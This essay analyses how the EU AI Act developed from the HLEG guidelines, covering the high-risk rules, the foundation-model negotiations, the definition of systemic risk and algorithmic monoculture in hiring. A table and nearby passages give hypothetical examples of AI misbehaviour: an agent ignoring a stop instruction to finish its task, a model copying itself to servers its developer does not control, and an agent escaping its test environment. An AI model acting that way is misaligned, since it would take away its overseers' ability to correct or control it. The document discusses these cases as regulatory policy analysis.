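On the day the HLEG presented its guidelines, the European Commission responded with *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Commission supported all seven requirements and described them as intended for all AI systems in every industry, but said people should apply them in proportion to a system's impact. For example, an AI that suggests an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than one that misdiagnoses cancer, so it could have less supervision.

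The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed binding requirements only for high-risk applications. To count as high-risk, an application generally had to be used in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use had to be risky as well. A hospital's appointment system would not qualify, because a flaw in it would not normally do enough harm to justify legislation. Hiring tools and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, would count as high-risk in any sector. Companies with other AI products could volunteer for a quality label.

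The think tank cep approved of limiting the binding rules to high-risk applications. But it found the definition of high risk too imprecise to give companies legal certainty, because the Commission had not clarified when a risk is "significant".

The White Paper also narrowed the list of requirements. Feedback on the HLEG's assessment list had shown that existing law already reflected several of them, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. The European Commission therefore suggested rules on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with extra rules for remote biometric identification. The White Paper left societal and environmental well-being out of the planned law more than a year before the Commission proposed that law. The Commission wrote that its Coordinated Plan on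 AI, a programme of joint actions with the member states, "could" address this requirement.

The plan did not cover loss of control either. The White Paper said that developers largely define and constrain how AI products behave, and that humans programme the goals a system pursues. On that view, there is little reason to worry about a system escaping its developers' control. A footnote also put further measures against the criminal misuse of AI outside the paper's scope.

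### The proposal of April 2021

The European Commission's *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) summarises the options the Commission compared before it drafted the law. The lightest was a voluntary label. The strictest, which was closest to the HLEG's idea, was mandatory requirements for all AI systems regardless of risk. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Its public consultation had drawn 1,215 contributions, and most respondents had preferred a risk-based approach to blanket regulation.

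Cost was one of the Commission's main reasons for limiting the requirements to high-risk systems. It estimated that meeting them would cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. Users would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These sums are tolerable for a tool that decides who gets a job but would be hard to justify for a spam filter.

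The proposal had four tiers:

- **Prohibited practices.** These included harmful subliminal manipulation, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places.
- **High-risk systems.** Providers could sell them if they met the mandatory requirements.
- **Systems with transparency duties.** People had to know when they were dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
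- **Everything else.** The proposal added no duties.

The proposal included weaker versions of some of the red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann had suggested to the HLEG. It partially banned citizen scoring and automated facial identification, and for covert AI it required disclosure. It did not cover autonomous weapons because it excluded military AI.

### How product-safety law works

The rules for high-risk systems follow the model of EU law on products such as toys, machinery and medical devices. Lawmakers set essential requirements in general terms, for example that a toy must not choke a small child. European standards organisations then write harmonised standards with the technical details, such as how to test for small parts. Manufacturers don't have to use these standards, but products that meet them are presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standards cover.

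Before selling the product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, checking and documenting that the product meets the requirements. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body must take part. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the product and can sell it throughout the EU. National authorities inspect products on the market and can order companies to withdraw them.

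Under product law, a manufacturer's duties depend on the product's intended purpose. Selling a blade for surgery, for example, carries different duties from selling a similar blade for cutting vegetables. The European Commission's proposal also classified AI systems by their intended purpose. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside check, or if its use was listed in Annex III. The Commission limited this list to uses whose risks had already materialised or were likely to do so in the near future. It could add more uses, but only within the areas already listed.

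Hiring is on the list, so the software firm's tool for ranking job applicants is high-risk. The firm has to manage the tool's risks, test it, document it and check its own compliance. It then registers the tool in an EU database and adds the CE marking. Under the proposal, most systems on the list, except remote biometric identification, needed no outside assessor. The Commission justified this by arguing that the industry was changing quickly and that few people yet had the expertise to audit AI. A company can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose. If the supermarket chain bought a program for sorting customer complaints and used it to rank job applicants, the chain would take on the provider's duties.

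*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the CE marking as a kind of heuristic. The supermarket chain, which cannot examine the tool's code, can look for the marking instead. The marking helps only if the assessment behind it is reliable.

### What became of each requirement

According to the Commission, the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the HLEG's guidelines. These high-risk requirements kept their article numbers in the final Act (European Union, 2024). The table shows where each of the guidelines' seven requirements went.

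| HLEG requirement | Main successor for high-risk systems | What the successor leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 (human oversight) | Helping people make their own informed choices |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 (risk management) and 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 (data and data governance) | Most of privacy, which the GDPR covers |
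| Transparency | Articles 11 (technical documentation), 12 (logs) and 13 (information for deployers) | Explanations for the people affected, which Article 86 covers for some decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 (checking data for bias) | Diverse teams and consulting the people affected |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None in Articles 9 to 15 | Almost everything |
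| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12, with Articles 17 (quality management) and 43 (conformity assessment) | Most forms of redress, although Article 85 lets people complain to an authority |

Several requirements became narrower when they were made law. Transparency in Article 13 is mainly for the deployer, so the software firm has to explain its tool to the supermarket chain but not to the applicants. The bias checks in Article 10 concern the data, so a firm can examine its data carefully and still sell a tool that puts forward fewer women than men, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

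Societal and environmental well-being was the requirement least carried over into binding law. It is covered largely by Article 95, which encourages voluntary codes of conduct on subjects such as the HLEG's guidelines, energy use, inclusive design and effects on vulnerable people. Some parts are binding. For example, systems intended to influence how people vote are high-risk, and employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system at work. But a system that was not intended to influence votes does not become high-risk just because it distorts an election.

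This requirement fits badly into a conformity assessment, which covers a single product before it goes on sale. The software firm can measure its tool's accuracy in advance, but not what will happen to a region's job market if every large employer buys the tool. The European Commission had conceded in the White Paper that some requirements, such as the duty to provide information, would not be suitable for a prior check. Checking a product's effect on democracy is much harder than checking whether it comes with adequate instructions.

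### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The Act also changed what counts as a good enough AI system. The 2019 guidelines described qualities that developers should aim for in any system. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify its risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and ensure that the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Like ALTAI, the Act sets no numerical pass mark, although technical standards may supply some.

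Lawmakers disagreed about how much providers should have to do to reduce risks. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares the Commission's proposal, which would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", with Parliament's, which also considered what is reasonable. Suppose another million euros of testing would cut the hiring tool's error rate from 2% to 1.9%. Read strictly, the Commission's wording would require the firm to spend the money, but Parliament's might not. The paper supports Parliament's approach as more proportionate. The final wording, "technically feasible", comes from Parliament's amendments, but lawmakers dropped Parliament's condition that the remaining risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable.

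*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) argues that the Commission conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The Commission's proposal banned AI with unacceptable risks and allowed high-risk AI to go on sale once its remaining risks were acceptable. It thus divided AI sharply into trustworthy and untrustworthy, and left it mostly to providers to classify their own products. Laux and colleagues think trustworthiness has to be established over time, through repeated controls, communication and accountability. Trustworthiness also depends on the institution that uses the system, and a provider cannot assess that institution before the sale.

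They also doubt that such a law can create trust. They reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector, and none of the empirical studies had participants from the EU. One study in Japan found that people trusted government chatbots less for parenting advice than for questions about sorting waste. Neither use counted as high-risk in the proposal, so its categories would not have reflected this difference. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, may not help much either. Providers could choose and pay their own, so an assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

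The HLEG connected trustworthiness with acceptability before the Commission did. As Laux and colleagues point out, the HLEG had used the notion of acceptable risk, though the White Paper did not. The HLEG's guidelines tell developers to prevent "unacceptable harm" and to look for ethically acceptable trade-offs. The proposal also included monitoring after the sale and reports of serious incidents, so the assessment was not entirely a one-off. The criticism is strongest on who decides, because a company that wants to sell a product is a poor judge of how much risk other people should accept.

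Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021), in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, share this concern. The HLEG had assumed that trustworthy AI would be lawful without examining whether the law itself was adequate. They argue that it is adequate only if it protects fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy, and that the proposal fell short on all three:

- It treated fundamental rights too technocratically. A right is a claim that each person has, and interfering with it requires a strict test of necessity and proportionality. If the hiring tool discriminates against one applicant, a low error rate overall does not make that acceptable.
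- It relied too much on providers' own assessments, and gave people harmed by AI no right to complain or seek redress.
- It gave the public no say in which remaining risks were acceptable, or in the technical standards.

Lawmakers addressed some of these criticisms. The final Act lets people complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. But providers still assess most high-risk systems themselves.

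Yet Smuha and colleagues "very warmly" welcomed the proposal as a whole, because it was binding. The HLEG's requirements applied to all AI systems, but a company that ignored them faced no penalty. Authorities can enforce a narrower duty that specifies who must do what, for which product and by when. They would struggle to fine a company for failing to contribute to societal well-being without a definition of what that means. Limiting the duties to listed uses also lets authorities concentrate on the systems most likely to hurt people. Bryson (2025), in *From Definition to Regulation*, calls the Act "rock-solid", but Bryson also advised on it from its earliest stages.

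The duties for hiring tools cannot be enforced yet, because they will not apply until December 2027. The label "trustworthy" is also open to question. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* notes that the final Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting an explicit policy goal for human trust. Calling such systems "compliant" instead would change the rules little.

### Parliament's Article 4a

In June 2023, Parliament tried to bring the HLEG's principles back for all AI. A new Article 4a in its negotiating position would have required everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles, which were all of the HLEG's requirements except accountability. The sixth, social and environmental well-being, included monitoring AI's long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy. The article covered both AI systems and "foundation models", Parliament's term for large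 models that others can adapt to many tasks.

Article 4a was weaker than it looked. Providers of high-risk systems would have complied with the principles by meeting the requirements that already applied to them. Providers of foundation models would have complied by following a separate set of duties. Everyone else could have used standards or voluntary codes, which the article said would create no new obligations. The maker of a book recommender would therefore have had a legal duty to make it fair, but an authority would have struggled to punish the maker for neglecting that duty.

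Article 4a was dropped during negotiations with the Council. Much of its wording moved to Recital 27, which can help courts interpret the Act but cannot impose a duty by itself. The recital lists all seven of the HLEG's principles but explains only the six from Article 4a, so accountability has no definition. Another recital says that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the HLEG's guidelines into account. It already appears in the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024), a draft from January of that year.

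Losing Article 4a was a modest loss for ordinary AI systems but mattered more in principle for models. The article would have applied the HLEG's list, in binding law, to models with no specific intended use.

### A model without a purpose

The rules for high-risk systems work when a provider can say what its product is for. The laboratory that trained the hiring tool's language model cannot name a single purpose, because customers also use the model for tutoring, programming and many other purposes.

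Without an intended purpose, the model is not high-risk, so the requirements do not apply. Even if they applied, they would be hard to follow. Articles 10 and 14 tie training data and human oversight to how people will use the system, so the laboratory would have the same difficulty as with ALTAI.

The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), proposed by Slovenia while it was chairing the Council's meetings, included an article stating that general-purpose AI systems have no intended purpose and that selling or using one does not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The duties would begin only when another company gave the system a purpose, and that company would often be badly placed to fulfil them. A software firm that builds a hiring tool on a laboratory's model can document the tool, but it cannot inspect the model's training data or retrain the model.

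Lawmakers could instead have treated every general-purpose model as high-risk because someone might use it for hiring. The laboratory would then have had to prepare for every use on the list, including many that none of its customers had in mind. Even this would have missed dangers that are not on the list, such as the use of a model to plan cyberattacks, which no company sells it for. Article 9 does cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only for systems that are already high-risk. The software firm would therefore have to consider how someone might abuse its high-risk hiring tool, but the laboratory would not have to do the same for the far more versatile model inside it.

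## Why did lawmakers add "systemic risk", and what does the definition say?

The Commission's 2021 proposal placed almost no duties on the companies that train models. Kutterer (2024) points out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that suppliers of software, data and "pre-trained models" only had to cooperate with whoever built the finished system. The Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers, and assumed that a firm building a high-risk system would get the information it needed from its suppliers. By December 2023, negotiators had agreed on separate duties for the most capable models, based on a category of risk that was not in the proposal.

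### General-purpose models enter the law

The Council started work on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed. Slovenia's 2021 text exempted general-purpose systems. France, which chaired the Council next, proposed in June 2022 to extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems used in high-risk settings. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 kept this approach but left the details to a later legal act, which postponed a dispute between increasingly divided governments. It also had a large loophole, because a company could avoid the requirements by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use. The laboratory in the earlier example could have banned hiring and every other listed use in its terms, and would then have had no duties, however dangerous its model was.

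OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that its popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament had been slower than the Council, so it still had time to respond.

Parliament's position of June 2023 regulated the models themselves. It covered "foundation models", which Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* describes as trained on broad data at scale and designed for general output. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains that a new Article 28b applied to the providers of these models, not their users. Providers would have had to identify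 and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment, involve independent experts, and document any risks they could not remove. Providers of generative models would have had extra duties, such as publishing a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, said the aim was a "holistic value chain" approach. If a language model picks up a bias in training, the laboratory can address it once; otherwise, thousands of customers would each have to discover it. *A law for foundation models* argued that a law organised around fixed uses was "too static for AI made in 2023".

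### The dispute of November 2023

Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, proposed tiered rules for foundation models. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reports that the plan had stricter rules for "high-impact" models. According to Gulf News, negotiators wanted to address concerns about powerful models such as GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups.

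Google (2023) disagreed, arguing in an October paper that a model's size or popularity does not predict its risk, and that thresholds based on computing power or user numbers would create loopholes. It wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses.

In November, France, Germany and Italy also came out against binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper, which Table.Media obtained (*AI Act*, 2023), proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The governments argued that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", as TechInformed quotes the paper, and objected to "un-tested norms". Developers would have published model cards, short documents describing a model. According to Euractiv (2023), the three governments wanted no penalties until there had been systematic breaches of the codes and a study of what had gone wrong. A parliamentary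 official told Euractiv that this was "a declaration of war". Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the governments' position to pressure from their domestic AI companies.

The argument about applications works well for hiring, because a language model does not reject anyone until an employer uses it to rank applicants, and the law already covered the ranking tool. It works badly for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where there is no commercial application to regulate. The objection to untested rules was stronger, because even after the deal, Kutterer found no common method for defining systemic risk and little experience of assessing it in the technology sector.

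### The deal of December 2023

The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but, according to Taylor Wessing, weakened the rules overall. The final round of talks began on 6 December, and negotiators settled the rules on foundation models within the first 22 hours. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

Parliament got binding duties for models, but the heaviest duties covered only the most capable models instead of all foundation models. The three governments got codes, but these became a way to comply with legal duties instead of replacing them. Parliament formally adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it on 21 May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July.

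The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, already used "systemic risk", a term from finance. Like the general-purpose AI rules, it has two tiers, with basic duties for all platforms and heavier ones for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Kutterer suggests that this resemblance, the pressure to finish the AI rules and the debate about AI as a threat to human existence all probably influenced the result. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues more critically that "systemic risk" stood in for uncertainty about what these models might do.

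Google had called tiers a radical departure from the Act's risk-based approach. Kutterer disagrees because systemic risks are inherently not limited to one use, and a risk-based law can cover them too. Google's objection is convincing only if "risk-based" has to mean "based on use". Carey partly agrees with Google because the Act sorts models into only two groups, with and without systemic risk, and so loses the proportionality that risk-based regulation should have.

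### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(65), which the European Commission reproduces on its AI Act Service Desk, packs several conditions into one sentence.

**"Specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models"** means that the risk has to come from what a model can do. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a model's status depends partly on its competitors. The scope of the duties depends most on the word "specific", which is also the hardest word in the definition to interpret.

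The definition describes a systemic risk as "**having a significant impact on the Union market**", but the Act does not define "significant". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) offers two readings of "Union market". On the narrow reading, the impact has to be economic. The phrase may reflect the Act's legal basis, an article of the EU treaties that allows laws harmonising the internal market. On the broad reading, which the paper prefers, the EU's market is a legal construction that includes fundamental rights, so large-scale violations of those rights count as an impact on it.

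The choice matters little for catastrophes, since a pandemic or an attack on the power grid would disrupt the economy, but it matters more for harm to rights. A model that consistently ranks older applicants too low may have a small, hard-to-measure economic effect even though the unfairness is serious. Hacker and colleagues point out that the DSA has the same legal basis but no market condition, so the treaties did not force lawmakers to include one.

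Under the definition, models can have a significant impact "due to their reach, or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A model has reach when many people and companies depend on it. The negative effects can be on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The December 2023 version that Kutterer describes joined reach and negative effects with "and", so the change to "or" widened the definition. Parliament's Article 28b also listed the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The definition leaves out the environment, and democracy and the rule of law have to fit under "society as a whole".

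The words "reasonably foreseeable" exclude pure speculation but do not require the harm to have happened before. The HLEG called its long-term concerns speculative in 2018, so by its own description they might have failed this test.

The definition covers risks that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". This chain runs from the laboratory through companies such as the software firm to the supermarket chain and its applicants. Every product built on a flawed model may inherit the flaw. Hacker and colleagues call this vertical spread and contrast it with the horizontal spread among a platform's users, which the DSA addresses.

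This condition fits accidents and bias better than the most serious dangers. Someone can use a chatbot to design a pathogen without any intermediate companies, and the disease then spreads from person to person. The definition can still cover this if the value chain includes the model's end users, or if the condition is met when many products give access to the same dangerous ability.

### How a model comes under the duties

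Article 3 only defines terms, while *Article 51* (European Commission) sets out two ways a model can count as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

Article 51 does not mention the rest of the definition of systemic risk. Read literally, it covers any very capable model, even one that poses no large-scale danger. Hacker and colleagues reject this reading, giving the example of an advanced model with near-perfect safeguards. They argue that a model must also pose an actual systemic risk to qualify. The Act partly allows for this by letting a provider argue that its model, despite meeting the criteria, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.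 In practice, a very capable model is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider rebuts the presumption. Kutterer thinks lawmakers may have included this option because so little was known about the risks of such models.

Kutterer calls the definitions tautological, and the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* calls the definition of systemic risk "somewhat tautological". A model has systemic risk if it is among the most capable, and a risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of such models. The definition of systemic risk also includes conditions on impact and spread, so it is not completely circular. But a provider could read both definitions without learning which dangers to test for.

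Providers of these models have four duties under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu):

1. **Evaluate the model** with standardised, up-to-date methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously.
2. **Assess and mitigate systemic risks** at EU level, including their sources, whether they arise from the model's development, release or use.
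3. **Track and report serious incidents**, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
4. **Protect the model and its physical infrastructure** with adequate cybersecurity, so that nobody can steal or tamper with it.

The second duty is the broadest, and Article 55 does not specify how far providers must reduce a risk. For high-risk systems, by contrast, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

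The third duty covers only serious incidents, which Article 3(49) defines by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. If an AI agent escaped from its test environment and someone stopped it before it did any harm, the escape would probably not meet this definition, even though it would be strong evidence of a control problem.

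### What Recital 110 adds

The Act's main description of these dangers is in *Recital 110* (European Commission). Like any recital, it guides interpretation but imposes no duties.

Recital 110 first lists broad kinds of harm, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then says that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and lists factors that influence them. Some of these, such as reliability, fairness and security, are close to the HLEG's requirements. In 2019 they were goals that every system should meet, whereas the recital lists them because they make large-scale harm more or less likely. Other factors, such as a model's autonomy, its access to tools and the chance that someone removes its safeguards, have no clear equivalent among the seven requirements.

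The recital ends with a list of risks that "international approaches" had identified. The table gives each one with an example.

| Risk in Recital 110 | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse, or unintended problems of control related to alignment with human intent | An agent ignores an instruction to stop because stopping would prevent it from finishing its task |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | A model helps a novice through the steps of making a weapon that previously required an expert |
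| Offensive cyber capabilities | A model finds an unknown flaw in hospital software and writes the code to exploit it |
| Interaction and tool use | A model with access to industrial controls shuts down a water plant |
| Self-replication, or training other models | A model copies itself to servers that its developer does not control |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | A model used by many employers ranks one ethnic group too low |
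| Disinformation and harm to privacy | A model writes thousands of false news stories before an election |
| Chain reactions | A failure in one bank's AI system spreads and halts payments across a city |

The recital's list of risks is very mixed. It includes chain reactions that could affect up to an entire city, field of activity or community, but also bias that poses risks to individuals as well as to communities and societies. These two items are hard to reconcile if "systemic" is supposed to mean a particular size of harm.

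### Does the Act engage with alignment and control?

Khutsishvili (2025) argues in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* that the Act reflects AI safety researchers' worries but "stops short" of engaging with alignment, control or corrigibility. An aligned AI pursues what people intend, and a corrigible one lets people correct it or shut it down.

As a statement about the text, this is wrong about alignment and self-replication, two of the three concepts. Recital 110 refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and mentions self-replication shortly afterwards. Khutsishvili quotes the recital's sentence on capabilities and reach, but not the next one, which contains the phrase about alignment. The recital does not mention corrigibility, although "issues of control" could include a model that resists correction.

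A weaker version of the criticism is fair. The Act does not explain what alignment is, how to measure it or how much control is enough. The words appear in Recital 110, not in Article 55, and the recital says only that international approaches have identified a need to pay attention to these issues. It does not explain the risk, whereas a footnote in the HLEG's 2018 draft described how an AI's goals might drift as it redesigned itself. But that footnote created no duties, while the recital helps interpret a binding duty to assess systemic risks. The Code of Practice later required its signatories to always assess the risk of loss of control.

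Khutsishvili also objects that the Act treats systemic risk as a technical property of models and overlooks where and how people use them. Recital 110 partly addresses this by listing reach, misuse, access to tools and release strategies among the influences on risk. However, it does not cover the institutions that use a model, such as a public authority that lets its staff rely on AI without checking the results.

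### Three readings of "specific"

The recital mentions both bias and biological weapons, but to count as systemic, a risk must also be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read that word.

On the first reading, the whole category of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost every risk. Biological misuse would not count, because older models can also give some help with biological weapons, and neither would discrimination, which is common in older models. Kutterer examined the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 and found that most had already appeared in smaller predecessors. One that seemed new was the model's interaction with other systems, which let it find dangerous alternatives to things its safeguards blocked. If only such new categories counted, most of Recital 110 would serve no purpose.

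Under the second reading, a risk is specific if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people who try to make a dangerous pathogen succeed without AI, 2 in 10,000 succeed with an older model and 20 in 10,000 succeed with the newest one. If each success causes the same harm, the total risk is ten times greater with the newest model than with the older one, so biological misuse counts as a specific risk.

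Discrimination may not count as a systemic risk. Suppose an older model and the newest one both rank a qualified woman below a less qualified man in 5% of comparisons. The newest model adds no risk, so on this reading its bias is not systemic, even if employers use it to screen 100 million applications. The bias would be systemic if advanced models discriminated in ways that older ones could not, for instance by inferring ethnicity from subtle features of a person's writing.

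Under the third reading, the risk only has to come from a capability that advanced models have, even if other models have it too. Writing text is such a capability, so both biological misuse and discrimination would count.

| Reading of "specific" | Biological misuse | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| The category of risk exists only in the most advanced models | Excluded | Excluded |
| The level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models | Included if they give much more help | Excluded unless they make it significantly worse |
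| The risk comes from a capability that advanced models have | Included | Included |

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the more open third reading but conclude that the second prevails. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities, which suggests a comparison of capability levels. Article 51 measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted. The Commission's guidelines also treat these capabilities as particular to the most advanced models. The third reading would also make the word "specific" nearly redundant.

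*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) adopts the Act's definition but effectively ignores the condition, treating systemic risk as large-scale risk to society. It reviews 86 documents, selected from an initial 1,781, and identifies 13 categories of risk, including loss of control, discrimination, environmental damage and the concentration of power. The review covers what academics regard as systemic, which is useful for deciding what to study. However, the researchers did not check whether advanced models make each risk worse, so the review does not establish that each one meets the legal test.

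The second reading is probably the best interpretation of the current text, but it oddly makes the Act's heaviest duties for models depend on how much more dangerous the newest models are than their predecessors. A danger that is already serious in older models and stays the same in new ones falls outside the definition.

### A moving target

The comparison with "the most advanced" models causes another problem, because those models keep changing. Suppose a laboratory releases a leading model in 2025 and thousands of companies build products on it. By 2027, its competitors have far better models. The old model no longer has high-impact capabilities as Article 3(64) defines them, so it could lose its systemic-risk status, even though the same companies still use it and it is no safer. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". They add that if progress slowed and many models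 became about equally good, it would be unclear which ones counted as the most advanced.

The compute threshold makes this less of a problem for now. It is a fixed number, so a model above it does not leave the category just because a better one appears. But the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and a higher threshold could exclude older models.

Hacker and colleagues suggest that the Act should define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and state separately which models carry the duties. They accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to regulate only some models, such as sparing small companies or concentrating enforcement where it is most useful. But they object that the Act presents this choice as a fact about where systemic risk can arise. Their counterexample is "nudification", in which ordinary image models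 turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Lawmakers dealt with sexual deepfakes by adding a prohibition in 2026, without using the systemic-risk rules.

Theodoros Karathanasis, a research fellow at the Chair AI Regulation, is more worried about how companies will use the unclear wording. The Chair's *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, which summarizes his paper, identifies "high-impact" and "significant impact" as a source of confusion. The first describes a model's capabilities and the second its effect on the market, but the similar wording makes it hard to tell where a risk comes from and how far it must extend. A provider could therefore admit that a risk is significant but deny that it is systemic. Kutterer also expected the ambiguity to encourage providers to contest their classification.

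Unclear wording can also help a regulator that wants to interpret the law broadly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that its guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on those guidelines, so a provider that reads "specific" differently may have to defend its reading in court.

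## Does "systemic" mean many systems failing together, or one dangerous model?

Lawmakers took the term "systemic risk" from finance but changed its meaning. In finance, it is the risk that a whole system breaks down because its parts depend on each other or on the same thing. In the AI Act, it is mostly the risk of severe, widespread harm from one very capable model. The two meanings overlap when thousands of companies build on a single flawed model. Only one of them applies when many models fail together but none is dangerous, or when one model is dangerous and the rest work well.

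### The meaning in finance

Carey quotes Kaufman and Scott's definition of systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". The sign of this risk is correlation, meaning that most or all of the parts move together. The 2010 EU regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the financial system as a whole, defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

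Such a breakdown can happen through contagion, when one bank cannot repay a second, which then cannot repay a third. It can also come from shared exposure. If many banks hold the same kind of mortgage, they all lose money when house prices fall, even if they have never lent to each other. A supervisor who examines one bank at a time may find each one sound and miss the danger.

AI can expose many organisations to the same failure even without advanced capabilities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of HireVue, a vendor whose hiring algorithms more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used in 2023. A long outage at HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers.

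Carey points out that systemic risk in finance arises from links between institutions within the system, whereas the AI Act also covers risks that arise from a model's interaction with society. The Act's concept is therefore broader in that it can include damage to democracy or public health, but narrower in that the risk has to come from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

### Ten employers and one model

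Suppose ten employers each use an AI tool to screen job applicants, and each tool wrongly rejects 10% of the qualified ones. If the tools make their errors independently, the chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant who applies to every employer is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same model and it judges her the same way each time, the chance is 10%.

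| | Ten independent tools | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants each employer wrongly rejects | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of wrongful rejections per applicant | 1 | 1 |
| Applicants with at least one wrongful rejection | 65% | 10% |
| Applicants whom all ten employers wrongly reject | 0.00000001% | 10% |

The total number of errors is the same in both cases. With independent tools, many applicants are wrongly rejected once or twice but can still be accepted elsewhere, whereas a shared model wrongly rejects the same one in ten applicants at every employer. An auditor who tests one employer's tool will measure a 10% error rate either way. The auditor has to compare the same applicants' results across several employers to see the difference.

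Both columns are extremes. Human recruiters make some of the same errors, because some good applicants have CVs that look weak to everyone. Employers that share a model may give it different instructions. Real hiring tools fall somewhere in between, and researchers have tried to measure where.

### How a more accurate tool can make hiring worse

The theory goes back to Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In farming, "monoculture" means growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. People had mostly worried that it would fail badly when conditions changed unexpectedly, but Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that it can do harm even in normal conditions.

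In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly mild assumptions, however accurate the humans are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what the other did. Yet the two firms would hire better people overall if both used humans instead of that algorithm.

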